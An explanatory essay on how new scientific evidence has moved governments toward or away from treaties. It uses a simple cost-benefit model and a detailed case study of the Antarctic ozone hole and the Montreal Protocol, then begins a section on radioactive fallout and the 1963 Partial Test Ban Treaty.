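# How new scientific evidence has moved states toward or away from treaties

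## How evidence can change a government's position on a treaty

Governments rely on scientists and engineers to work out how bad a harm is, what would reduce it and what the remedy would cost. They have done so for treaties that limit weapons, cut cross-border pollution and protect animals that no single state controls. Some governments have dropped their objections to a treaty shortly after a new finding on one of these questions. Others have kept their positions despite strong findings, and some findings have made governments less willing to agree.

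### From negotiating position to binding rule

A government starts with a negotiating position, which sets the terms its diplomats may accept and those they must refuse. Negotiators then settle the wording and adopt the text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), a conference that states call for this purpose adopts the text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule.

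Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it only shows that a state is willing to continue the process. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that has signed must also refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the international act by which that state consents to take on the treaty's obligations. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to seek any approval it needs at home, often a vote in parliament, and to pass the necessary laws. Most treaties with many members enter into force once a fixed number of states have ratified, and some also require ratification by a particular group of states. A state can also leave a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a party no longer has to comply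 once it has given sufficient notice of withdrawal.

States often tighten the rules afterwards by amending the treaty or adding to it, which is why many environmental agreements have two layers. Here, a convention is a treaty that often sets only a framework, and a protocol is a further treaty under it that sets specific duties. Diplomats use the words more loosely, and according to the United Nations guide, no precise naming scheme exists. The usual example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol, which the parties renegotiated several times in its first decade or so.

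When a treaty system has two layers, a convention and its protocols, a government can accept the convention while the science is still thin, because it requires little, and put off the expensive decision until researchers know more. A government can also change its position without signing anything new. A state that already belongs to a convention may drop its opposition to a protocol, ratify a text it signed years earlier, or vote for a deeper cut than it would have accepted before.

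### The joining condition

Much of the reason why a finding might move a government fits on one line. A state gains by joining a treaty when

p × D × r > C

Here p is the probability that the harm is real, and D is the damage this state would suffer from it, which is its vulnerability. The term r is the share of that damage the treaty would avert, given who joins and who complies. C is the cost of restraint, meaning everything the state gives up by joining, including the value of any weapon or product it forgoes. D and C must be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars over the same period. The left side is the damage the state can expect the treaty to spare it.

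This is the joining condition, a simplification for comparing cases rather than an established law of state behaviour. The reasoning behind it is common, though. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) explains support for environmental treaties by weighing a state's ecological vulnerability against its abatement costs, meaning what it must spend to reduce the pollution. C is broader than abatement costs so that the condition can also cover weapons.

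An invented state has D = 50, r = 0.8 and C = 10. Its advisers think the harm is probably a false alarm and put p at 0.1. The left side is 0.1 × 50 × 0.8 = 4, which is less than 10, so the state stays out. New research then persuades them that p is 0.6, which raises the left side to 24 and makes joining worthwhile. The physical world is the same in both calculations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta make the same point about real governments, whose perception of their vulnerability can change while the environment does not.

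The state's decision changes when p × 50 × 0.8 equals 10, that is, when p = 0.25. A study that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected damage but doesn't change the decision, and neither does one that raises p from 0.3 to 0.9, because p stays on the same side of 0.25. A finding's effect on policy therefore depends on where a government stood before, and a modest result can change one government's position while a much stronger result leaves another's unchanged.

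The table varies the other terms. All the figures are invented.

| What the state believes | p | D | r | C | p × D × r | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is unlikely | 0.1 | 50 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | No |
| The harm is likely | 0.6 | 50 | 0.8 | 10 | 24 | Yes |
| The harm is unlikely, but a cheap substitute exists | 0.1 | 50 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| The harm is likely, but others can cheat unseen | 0.6 | 50 | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | No |
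| The harm is likely, but falls mostly on others | 0.6 | 15 | 0.8 | 10 | 7.2 | No |

Neither r nor p can exceed 1, which limits how far evidence about either can move a state. In the top row, even proof that the treaty would work perfectly raises the left side only to 5. A state with D = 12 and the same r and C reaches only 9.6 when p = 1, so further research into whether the harm is real will not persuade it to join.

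### What evidence can act on

The most familiar way evidence changes a government's position is by changing p, the probability it assigns to the harm. A government may commission or receive a scientific assessment, a formal review in which experts state what is known and how certain it is. In the 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could chill the climate, and the argument was largely about how far to believe the calculation. Before the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, nobody could count the whales well enough to settle the matter. An industry that pays for work casting doubt on a finding is also trying to influence p, and it only has to keep p below the tipping point.

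Evidence about D is more local. West Germany came to support sulphur limits in the early 1980s after Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. Radioactive fallout from bomb tests, before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and industrial chemicals in the Arctic, before the 2001 Stockholm Convention, also gave governments evidence of harm to their own people. But a finding about D can also divide states. Suppose two states each expect damage of 50, with p = 0.6, r = 0.8 and C = 10. Both gain by joining. A better study then confirms the total of 100 but finds that 85 will fall on one state and 15 on the other. The treaty is now worth 40.8 to the first state and 7.2 to the second. Because 7.2 is less than C, the second state refuses to join a treaty it would have signed without the study.

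Some evidence concerns whether a treaty's limits are strict enough to help and whether the parties would keep to them. Verification, or how parties check on one another, matters most where cheating is tempting and easy to hide. For example, the long dispute over whether seismometers could tell a buried nuclear explosion from an earthquake stood in the way of a ban on underground tests.

Evidence can also change how much a state expects to lose by accepting limits. New technology often reduces that loss, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect reluctant states to accept stricter rules when it does. States also lose less by giving up a weapon that turns out to be less useful than they thought. Calculations about missile defence before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and expert judgements about germ weapons before the United States renounced them in 1969, lowered estimates of those weapons'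 value. Research that makes a weapon look more useful has the opposite effect.

New knowledge can end cooperation between states. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of studies on expert networks describes attempts to coordinate trade in commodities, which collapsed after research led specialists to agree that cooperation would not produce joint gains.

### What the condition leaves out

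The condition assumes that a state weighs costs and benefits as a single decision-maker, which governments seldom do. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) records in a note that in the 1980s the British Department of the Environment was willing to sign a European protocol on sulphur emissions, but Prime Minister Thatcher overruled the department. Officials and the prime minister presumably had much the same evidence. Costs and damage also fall on different people within a country. A small industry that would bear all of C may lobby harder than a large public that would share the benefit, and the need for domestic approval before ratification gives opponents another chance to block a treaty.

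Free riding is a more serious gap because it changes the arithmetic. The condition compares a world with the treaty to a world without it, but a government can often let other states join and still benefit. Suppose the others would avert 0.7 of the damage without this state and 0.8 with it. With p = 0.6 and D = 50, the full treaty is worth 0.6 × 50 × 0.8 = 24 to this state, but its own membership adds only 0.6 × 50 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 3. Joining costs 10, so the state does better by staying out. Tripling the damage to 150 would raise the benefit of joining only to 9, which is still less than the cost.

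Barrett's work is largely about free riding. No outside authority can enforce a treaty, so its members must penalize states that stay out, for instance by restricting trade with them. Such penalties usually hurt the states that impose them, and threats of large ones are hard to believe. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because the temptation to free ride then calls for the largest penalties. His models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) gave similarly pessimistic results for treaties over resources that many countries share. States can also free ride when all of them have signed, if the treaty requires little of any of them.

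Evidence that locates a threshold for catastrophe may make states more willing to join a treaty. If every state knows that the group will cross the threshold unless all do their part, a state that stays out loses the whole benefit of avoiding catastrophe. It therefore has reason to join if that benefit exceeds its cost of joining. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, finds that treaties can then coordinate states easily, provided the benefits are high relative to the costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change this result, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies typically makes coordination collapse.

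Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) report laboratory evidence for the same pattern in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. In a follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, behaviour changed sharply around a predicted dividing line between small and large uncertainty. Laboratory players don't answer to voters or industries, so these results are better evidence about the logic of the problem than about how governments behave. They suggest that the precision of a finding can matter as much as the severity of the danger it describes.

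The condition includes only what a state gains for itself, so it leaves out rivalry. A government that fears an adversary may refuse a treaty that benefits both sides if the adversary would benefit more. It may also refuse to give up a weapon, whatever the evidence, unless the adversary does too. One theory compared in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?* (Roberts, Parks and Vásquez, 2004) ties treaty-making to power, and its adherents cite powerful states that imposed environmental rules on others with no interest in them. A state that joins under such pressure does so for reasons that have little to do with p or D.

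Concern for prestige can lead states to support a treaty. Critics of environmental treaties say that many nations sign for the sake of their international image, and Roberts and colleagues partly agree. According to an interview study that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss, Japan's climate policy in the 1990s came partly from its wish to play an active role abroad. The study also attributed great influence to political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan who pushed for emission cuts regardless of the cost or the evidence of harm.

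### Telling whether evidence mattered

Many other forces also affect a government's position on a treaty, so a claim that science changed it needs support. Researchers can compare the government's position before and after the finding, examine the timing of the change, look at what officials said in private, and ask whether another cause would have produced the same change.

Judging whether evidence changed a government's position requires knowing that position in detail, including what the government was refusing the year before it signed. A finding may also explain one part of a position and not another. Negotiators of the European sulphur protocol settled on a cut of 30 per cent, a level that the 1994 article describes as purely political in origin. Knowledge of acid rain might still help to explain why states wanted a protocol.

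Timing can rule out a finding as the reason a government changed its position, but it can't prove that the finding was the reason. A government that changed course in March was not responding to results it first saw in June, but officials may have seen results long before publication. An old finding can also take effect years later, when a new minister arrives or a substitute for the restricted substance comes on the market.

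Private records are usually better evidence than speeches of why a government changed its position. A government that decided because of cost or alliance politics has good reason to cite science in public, and one that took the science seriously may prefer to talk about sovereignty. Minutes, internal memoranda and diaries show what officials were arguing about before they had a decision to defend. These records are also biased, because people write memoranda to win arguments, but they are harder to stage for later readers.

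The last check is the hardest, and Haas gives the fullest instructions for it. He studies epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy and whose advice governments seek. To show that a network had influence, he says researchers should identify its members and their beliefs, trace what they did and whom they reached over time, find the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and test rival explanations. He also recommends comparing countries where the network was active with countries where it wasn't, before, during and after its activity. Scholars still disagree about how much these networks explain alongside costs and vulnerability.

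Some scholars expect countries that belong to many international scientific bodies to ratify more environmental treaties. Even if they do, contact with science may not be the reason. Roberts and colleagues warn that underlying causes may drive both membership and ratification. Wealth is an obvious candidate, since rich countries can afford more scientists and more diplomats.

The outcome alone can't settle the question, as the invented state shows. Suppose that in a single year p rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and a new substitute cuts C from 10 to 3. The state joins, and either change would have been enough by itself. Now suppose that p rises only to 0.2 and C falls only to 7. The left side is 8, so the state joins again, but this time it needed both changes. An observer who saw only a finding followed by a signature would explain both years the same way. To tell them apart, the observer would need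 a second state that received the same finding but no substitute.

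## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet-B radiation. From the 1930s onwards, manufacturers used synthetic gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents because they are non-flammable, non-corrosive and non-toxic. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to limit CFCs. Several other things also changed in those two years, and the strongest evidence that CFCs caused the loss arrived only after the signing, although many accounts say that the 1985 report produced the treaty.

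### How CFCs destroy ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after people release them. The gases barely dissolve in water, so rain does not remove them, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift slowly upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

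Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through a cycle of two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a free oxygen atom releases the chlorine, which can destroy more ozone. The cycle stops when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and resumes when another reaction frees the chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

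In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland estimated that CFC molecules last 40 to 150 years. They calculated that if emissions stayed at their 1972 rate, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level then, and that ozone loss would keep growing for some years after emissions fell. A government that waited for proof would therefore face the damage for decades. Their calculation covered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew almost nothing about reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. The Antarctic loss turned out to depend on those surface reactions.

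### What governments knew in March 1985

Forecasts of ozone loss rose and fell over the next decade. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 7.5 per cent. Its next panel raised the figure to 16.5 per cent, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), while a British government report expressed doubt that such estimates meant much. A chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) gives the academy's later figures. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the academy's 1982 prediction that each 1 per cent of lost ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. The last column below multiplies that range by each forecast, a rough calculation that assumes cases rise in proportion to the loss.

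| Academy forecast | Eventual ozone loss | Implied extra skin cancer cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | 90,000 to 225,000 |
| About 1980 | 16.5% | 198,000 to 495,000 |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | 60,000 to 270,000 |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | 24,000 to 120,000 |

Measurements had not shown a loss of ozone either. A 1981 background paper for an ozone committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compared three statistical analyses of ground readings from the 1970s, one by the CFC manufacturer DuPont. The analyses showed ozone increases of 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 per cent, each smaller than its margin of error.

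In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and the exchange of information but did not limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had asked for a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, a use they had already mostly given up at home. The European Community, whose factories were running well below capacity, offered a cap on production capacity. The latest forecast of ozone loss had lowered the damage a government could expect, and each side wanted a rule whose cost it had already mostly paid.

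### The Halley measurements

Staff at Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that measures the ozone overhead from the ultraviolet light that gets through. According to the catalogue entry for *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* (Shanklin, 2017), the observing season ran from the end of August to mid-April, and readings at either end were less accurate because the sun was low. The main season began on 6 September, early enough to cover the weeks when the ozone loss occurred.

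*The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, describes how Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and began to clear a backlog of ozone readings that had sat on paper for years. For an open day, he compared one recent year with values from a decade earlier, expecting to show visitors that spray cans and Concorde's exhaust had not harmed the ozone layer. Instead, the recent spring values were lower. As he worked through the remaining years, he found a steady decline since the late 1970s.

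*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the result in *Nature* two months after the Vienna signing. UKRI says that by 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that early-spring ozone was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. (He also wrongly called the readings balloon measurements.) Either loss was far larger than scientists had expected. They had been looking for a global decline of about 1 per cent a decade, starting near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose.

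Farman and colleagues blamed chlorine. They reported that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, and argued that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to its rising chlorine levels. This was a reasoned guess, and it had serious rivals for two years. One theory was that ozone-poor air was welling up from below. Another, described in an Antarctic chapter hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was that solar activity was producing nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. Shanklin has since pointed out that the Halley measurements covered more than one solar cycle, which should have ruled out the solar theory at once.

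In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the explanation that scientists later accepted. When the stratosphere cools below −78°C in the polar winter, thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from inactive compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

### The satellite readings

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the agency's program converted each satellite signal into an ozone value by comparing it with 21 standard profiles. These ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of total ozone, and the program flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. Their account makes NASA's handling of the data seem more reasonable than the popular story, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, that the satellites had seen the hole for years while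 their software threw the readings away.

A large share of the satellite's Antarctic data for October 1983 fell outside the expected range and was flagged. The satellite team was running about nine months behind, so it saw the flags only in mid-1984. It first suspected the instrument, then checked the data against readings from the American station at the South Pole, which had reported normal values about twice as high. The station's figures were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels, and it later withdrew them. Its October 1984 readings agreed with the satellite's. In December 1984 the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, but the *Nature* paper came out before the conference.

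Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered the episode differently. In an interview quoted by a reader of RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Farman said that the system was flagging something like 70 per cent of the October data while nobody looked. The abstract, which RealClimate has posted, supports NASA's dates. The software did set the low readings aside, but the staff noticed them almost a year before the British paper appeared. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed his low values, but his letter reached a group that worked with balloons.

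### Four negotiating positions, 1985 to 1987

The United States had the strongest position, which predated the discovery of the hole. In 1977 Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and so endanger health. According to Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, a petition by environmental lawyers compelled the agency to draw up a plan long before the science was certain. When formal talks opened in December 1986, the American delegation proposed a freeze followed by a near-total phase-out.

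The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls in September 1986. In the spring of 1987, however, government officials hostile to regulation tried to weaken the US position and have its chief negotiator, Richard Benedick, removed. Benedick recalls a suggestion that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed the idea, and President Reagan personally reaffirmed his support for strong controls.

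The European Community, then twelve countries, was the main opponent. Benedick says that its position rested largely on data from a few companies, chiefly ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany, and that the Americans once came across an official instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. The Community wanted to limit production alone, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output, according to the American trade official Robert Reinstein in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. Under a production limit, European firms could supply their home customers by cutting exports, and everyone else would bear the shortage.

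Reinstein and a friend in the European Commission agreed over dinner and beer during the Geneva session that the treaty should limit both production and consumption. Their instructions barred them from proposing this themselves, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. The Europeans agreed fairly easily, but Reinstein had more trouble persuading the EPA. West Germany had also stopped defending its chemical industry, which left Britain and France more isolated within the Community.

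Japan opposed controls because its electronics makers depended on one CFC as a solvent. It gained some flexibility from a rule that counted the five controlled CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, which let a country make deeper cuts in one and keep more of another. The Soviet Union wanted to finish factories already in its five-year plan, and the protocol allowed this. Soviet and American negotiators shared an interest in halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires in military aircraft.

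The governments that signed the protocol in September 1987 agreed to freeze five CFCs at 1986 levels, halve them from mid-1998, and freeze three halons. Developing countries received a ten-year delay.

### Whether the hole produced the Protocol

UKRI says the Halley research "led directly to" the Protocol, and IISD says the discovery spurred governments on. Some of the evidence for this influence is weak. IISD lists the American ban on non-essential CFC aerosols among the responses to the hole, but the United States adopted that ban in 1978, before the discovery.

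Benedick's account is nearly the opposite. He says that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of records showed no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease. He told his delegation never to overstate the science, and he describes the treaty as preventive action against a danger predicted by theory. Bhartia and McPeters also think the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing. Reinstein, recalling the talks long afterwards, disagrees and counts the hole among the big events affecting them. He misdates the 50 per cent cut to 1992, but he was present at the negotiations.

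The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole mattered even though the delegates had set it aside, because it created a sense of crisis that made precaution seem reasonable. The unexplained loss of a third of the ozone over Antarctica also showed that the models could badly underestimate depletion, which favoured acting early.

The terms of the treaty support Benedick's account. The hole had opened at the chlorine levels of the early 1980s, and CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept rising even if emissions were halved. A government convinced that CFCs had caused the hole therefore had good reason to demand a full phase-out. Delegates instead accepted a 50 per cent cut, which made sense if the models were right that ozone losses would stay small.

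Litfin's argument fits better with states' willingness to negotiate at all. The *New York Times* printed the first satellite map of the hole in November 1985, and American industry changed its position ten months later. The timing suggests a link, though the EPA was already under legal pressure to act and DuPont had commercial reasons of its own. The British government's position is harder to reconcile with the popular claim. The government's own scientists found the hole, but it continued to oppose strong controls. Benedick says that it also stopped funding their work for political reasons, and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding because they wanted the question settled either way.

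A 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by UKRI, estimated that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery by Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin. That is hard to believe given NASA's abstract. Even if the British team had published nothing, NASA would have shown the same loss in Prague three months after the date of the *Nature* paper.

### Benefits, trade and substitutes

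The American position made sense without proof because the cost was so small compared with the possible damage. In a 1988 analysis of the rules that would carry out the Protocol, the EPA estimated the benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion in 1985 dollars, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and the costs at about $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion for the same cost.

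If those benefits depend on the CFC theory being true, the expected benefits of joining exceed the costs once the theory has a probability of about 0.6 per cent (21 divided by 3,600). For unilateral cuts the threshold is 1.5 per cent, so a sceptic who put the probability at 2 per cent would still have expected a gain from acting alone. The agency had an interest in justifying its own rule, and the total depends heavily on the value it put on deaths far in the future. But even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, the first threshold would rise only to about 6 per cent. The agency's analysis was published after the signing, but Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 1987, in time for his decision.

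On these figures, the United States also had no incentive to free ride, a problem that defeats many treaties. Other countries needed more persuasion. In 1987 members of Congress introduced bills to cut American use of CFCs and restrict imports from countries that did not do the same. According to a legal study cited by IISD, American pressure brought Japan and the Europeans to agreement.

The treaty contained trade measures. Reinstein argued in Montreal for restricting trade in three stages, first in the chemicals, then in products containing them, and then in products made with them, such as semiconductors. The final text banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, provided for a later list of products containing them, and asked only for a study of whether restricting trade in the third group was feasible. Reinstein says the aim was to tell countries like South Korea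 that they would gain nothing commercially by staying out.

Barrett's doubts about such penalties apply less here, because the restrictions would have helped the states that imposed them. Reinstein explains that early substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well, so refrigerators made without CFCs needed thicker walls. Korean refrigerators made with CFCs could have taken over the American market, and a ban on importing them would have protected American factories. Nearly every state joined, and the parties never had to use the restrictions.

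In 1987 substitutes for CFCs were being developed, but few were ready for sale. Shanklin has said alternatives were already available, while Benedick says the protocol's targets were at first beyond the best available technology. They may be referring to different products, since aerosol makers had switched in the 1970s and refrigerator makers had not. DuPont was developing hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do much less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons, which do none. Reinstein says ICI had no substitutes yet, and thinks the dispute between the United States and the European Community was partly a trade contest between firms that were ready for the new market and firms that were not. Peter Haas gives more of the credit for the protocol to a network of atmospheric scientists with allies in the American government.

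Substitutes arrived quickly once the treaty had created the prospect of a market for them. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T, working with a small Florida company, found that a cleaner made from citrus fruit could replace the solvent used to clean circuit boards. Benedick says the costs were well below predictions.

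### Proof, and the turn to a full phase-out

While delegates were finishing the text in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments into the ozone hole from southern Chile on a converted spy plane and a DC-8. Their preliminary results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review led by NASA, reported on all the ground and satellite records. It found that annual average ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic loss. The models behind the Protocol had predicted neither loss, so they were probably underestimating future losses too.

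The panel's findings gave governments a new target, which was to bring chlorine in the stratosphere back below 2 parts per billion. The natural level is 0.6, and Benedick explains that chlorine had tripled without visibly affecting Antarctic ozone before the collapse began at around 2. By 1988 it had reached 3 and was rising. Holding it there would make the hole permanent, and reaching the target meant ending emissions altogether.

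DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, is the clearest case in the ozone story of a finding followed by a change of mind. Early in March 1988 its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, a position CFC producers had defended publicly for years. Later that month, after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It closed its last CFC plant in 1999. Its work on substitutes made the decision cheaper, but that work was already under way when the chairman wrote his letter.

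Britain dropped its resistance during 1988, and in March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers agreed to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century, which they had opposed less than two years before. At London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the list. Two years later in Copenhagen they moved the CFC phase-out date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

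Scientific evidence did less to persuade poorer countries. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem", and neither India nor China signed in 1987. Both joined after the London meeting created a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. Nothing suggests that the Trends Panel's findings would have been enough without this reduction in cost.

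### Assessment panels and the CFC-11 emissions

The Protocol requires its parties to review the limits at least every four years, based on current science, technology and economics. For these reviews, the parties now rely on three panels, which assess the state of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Benedick credits an earlier assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, by about 150 scientists from several countries, with giving governments a common body of data before they began negotiating the Protocol.

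Industry representatives sit on the technology panel. Reinstein thinks this was essential, and describes turning to the company experts behind him in 1990 to ask whether the treaty should cover both forms of a solvent called trichloroethane. They told him that one form had no effect on ozone, and he left it out. Manufacturers also organised their own research. The 1989 assessment acknowledges a study of substitutes that fifteen CFC producers sponsored and more than 50 scientists worked on.

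The parties can act on a panel's findings in two ways. To add a chemical, they must amend the treaty, and each state then decides whether to ratify the amendment. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an adjustment by vote, which binds every party without further ratification.

The panels depend on monitoring, and in 2018 monitoring exposed a breach. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The treaty relies on states to report their own production, and they had been reporting almost none. In 2019 a second team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. According to *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to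 the discovery of the ozone hole*, the Chinese government then planned its own monitoring network. Emissions fell back within a couple of years, which Shanklin credits to Chinese government action. The episode is evidence about r, the share of the damage that a treaty averts, in the joining condition. Air measurements revealed a large violation, but only after about six years, and finding the source depended on having instruments downwind.

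Recovery is slow because the chlorine already in the stratosphere takes decades to leave. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if countries keep to the present rules. Those dates could change because greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere even as they warm the surface, and Anna Jones of the British Antarctic Survey warns that a colder stratosphere makes ozone loss worse.

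## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

Between 1945 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 400 nuclear weapons in the open air. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. The United States had been offering the Soviet Union the same kind of ban since 1959. Many accounts nonetheless credit the treaty, like the Montreal Protocol, to a single piece of research, in this case a survey of baby teeth in St. Louis, Missouri. The survey's first results were public by 1961, but the figure that most accounts quote did not exist when governments signed the treaty.

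### From the bomb to the bone

Strontium-90 is a radioactive form of strontium that only nuclear fission produces. Its half-life is about 29 years, so a child who absorbs it carries some of it for life. A large hydrogen bomb throws it into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the world before rain and snow bring it down. *Collecting data on a global scale* (de Chadarevian, 2024) describes how the first maps showed fallout in bands around the globe. It was heaviest in the northern hemisphere, far from the Pacific islands where the United States tested its largest weapons.

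Strontium behaves chemically like calcium and follows the same route from soil through plants and cows' milk into growing bones. According to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the Committee for Nuclear Information, the St. Louis group that collected the teeth, about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet comes from milk. Bone replaces its minerals slowly, so the strontium stays for years and irradiates the marrow. In animal experiments during the Second World War, it caused leukaemia and bone cancer. Iodine-131, another fission product, collects in the thyroid gland, but half of it decays in eight days, so it is most dangerous soon after a test.

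The crown of a tooth keeps a better record than bone because it stops exchanging minerals once it has formed. The survey's chemist, Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that the strontium-90 in a tooth was simply a constant, K, times the strontium-90 in cow's milk when the tooth was forming. A front baby tooth gets about 32 per cent of its calcium before birth and 68 per cent after. A pregnant woman's whole diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk does, and the foetus receives about 0.18 of that concentration. A bottle-fed baby takes up about 0.8 of the concentration in its milk. Therefore

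K = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

This is close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal reports for actual front teeth. Milk with 10 picocuries (a tiny unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium leaves a little over 6 picocuries per gram of calcium in the tooth.

### How fallout became a public issue

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, studied fallout in secret before most people had heard of it. In 1953 it began Project Sunshine, which gathered soil, plants and human bones from many countries. Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, report more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented.

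On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its force was about 15 megatons, nearly three times what its designers expected. Fallout landed on four inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, well outside the official danger zone. The boat's 23 crew members fell ill with radiation sickness, and its radio operator died that September. After the uproar, the US Atomic Energy Commission began to release data from Project Sunshine, its study of worldwide fallout.

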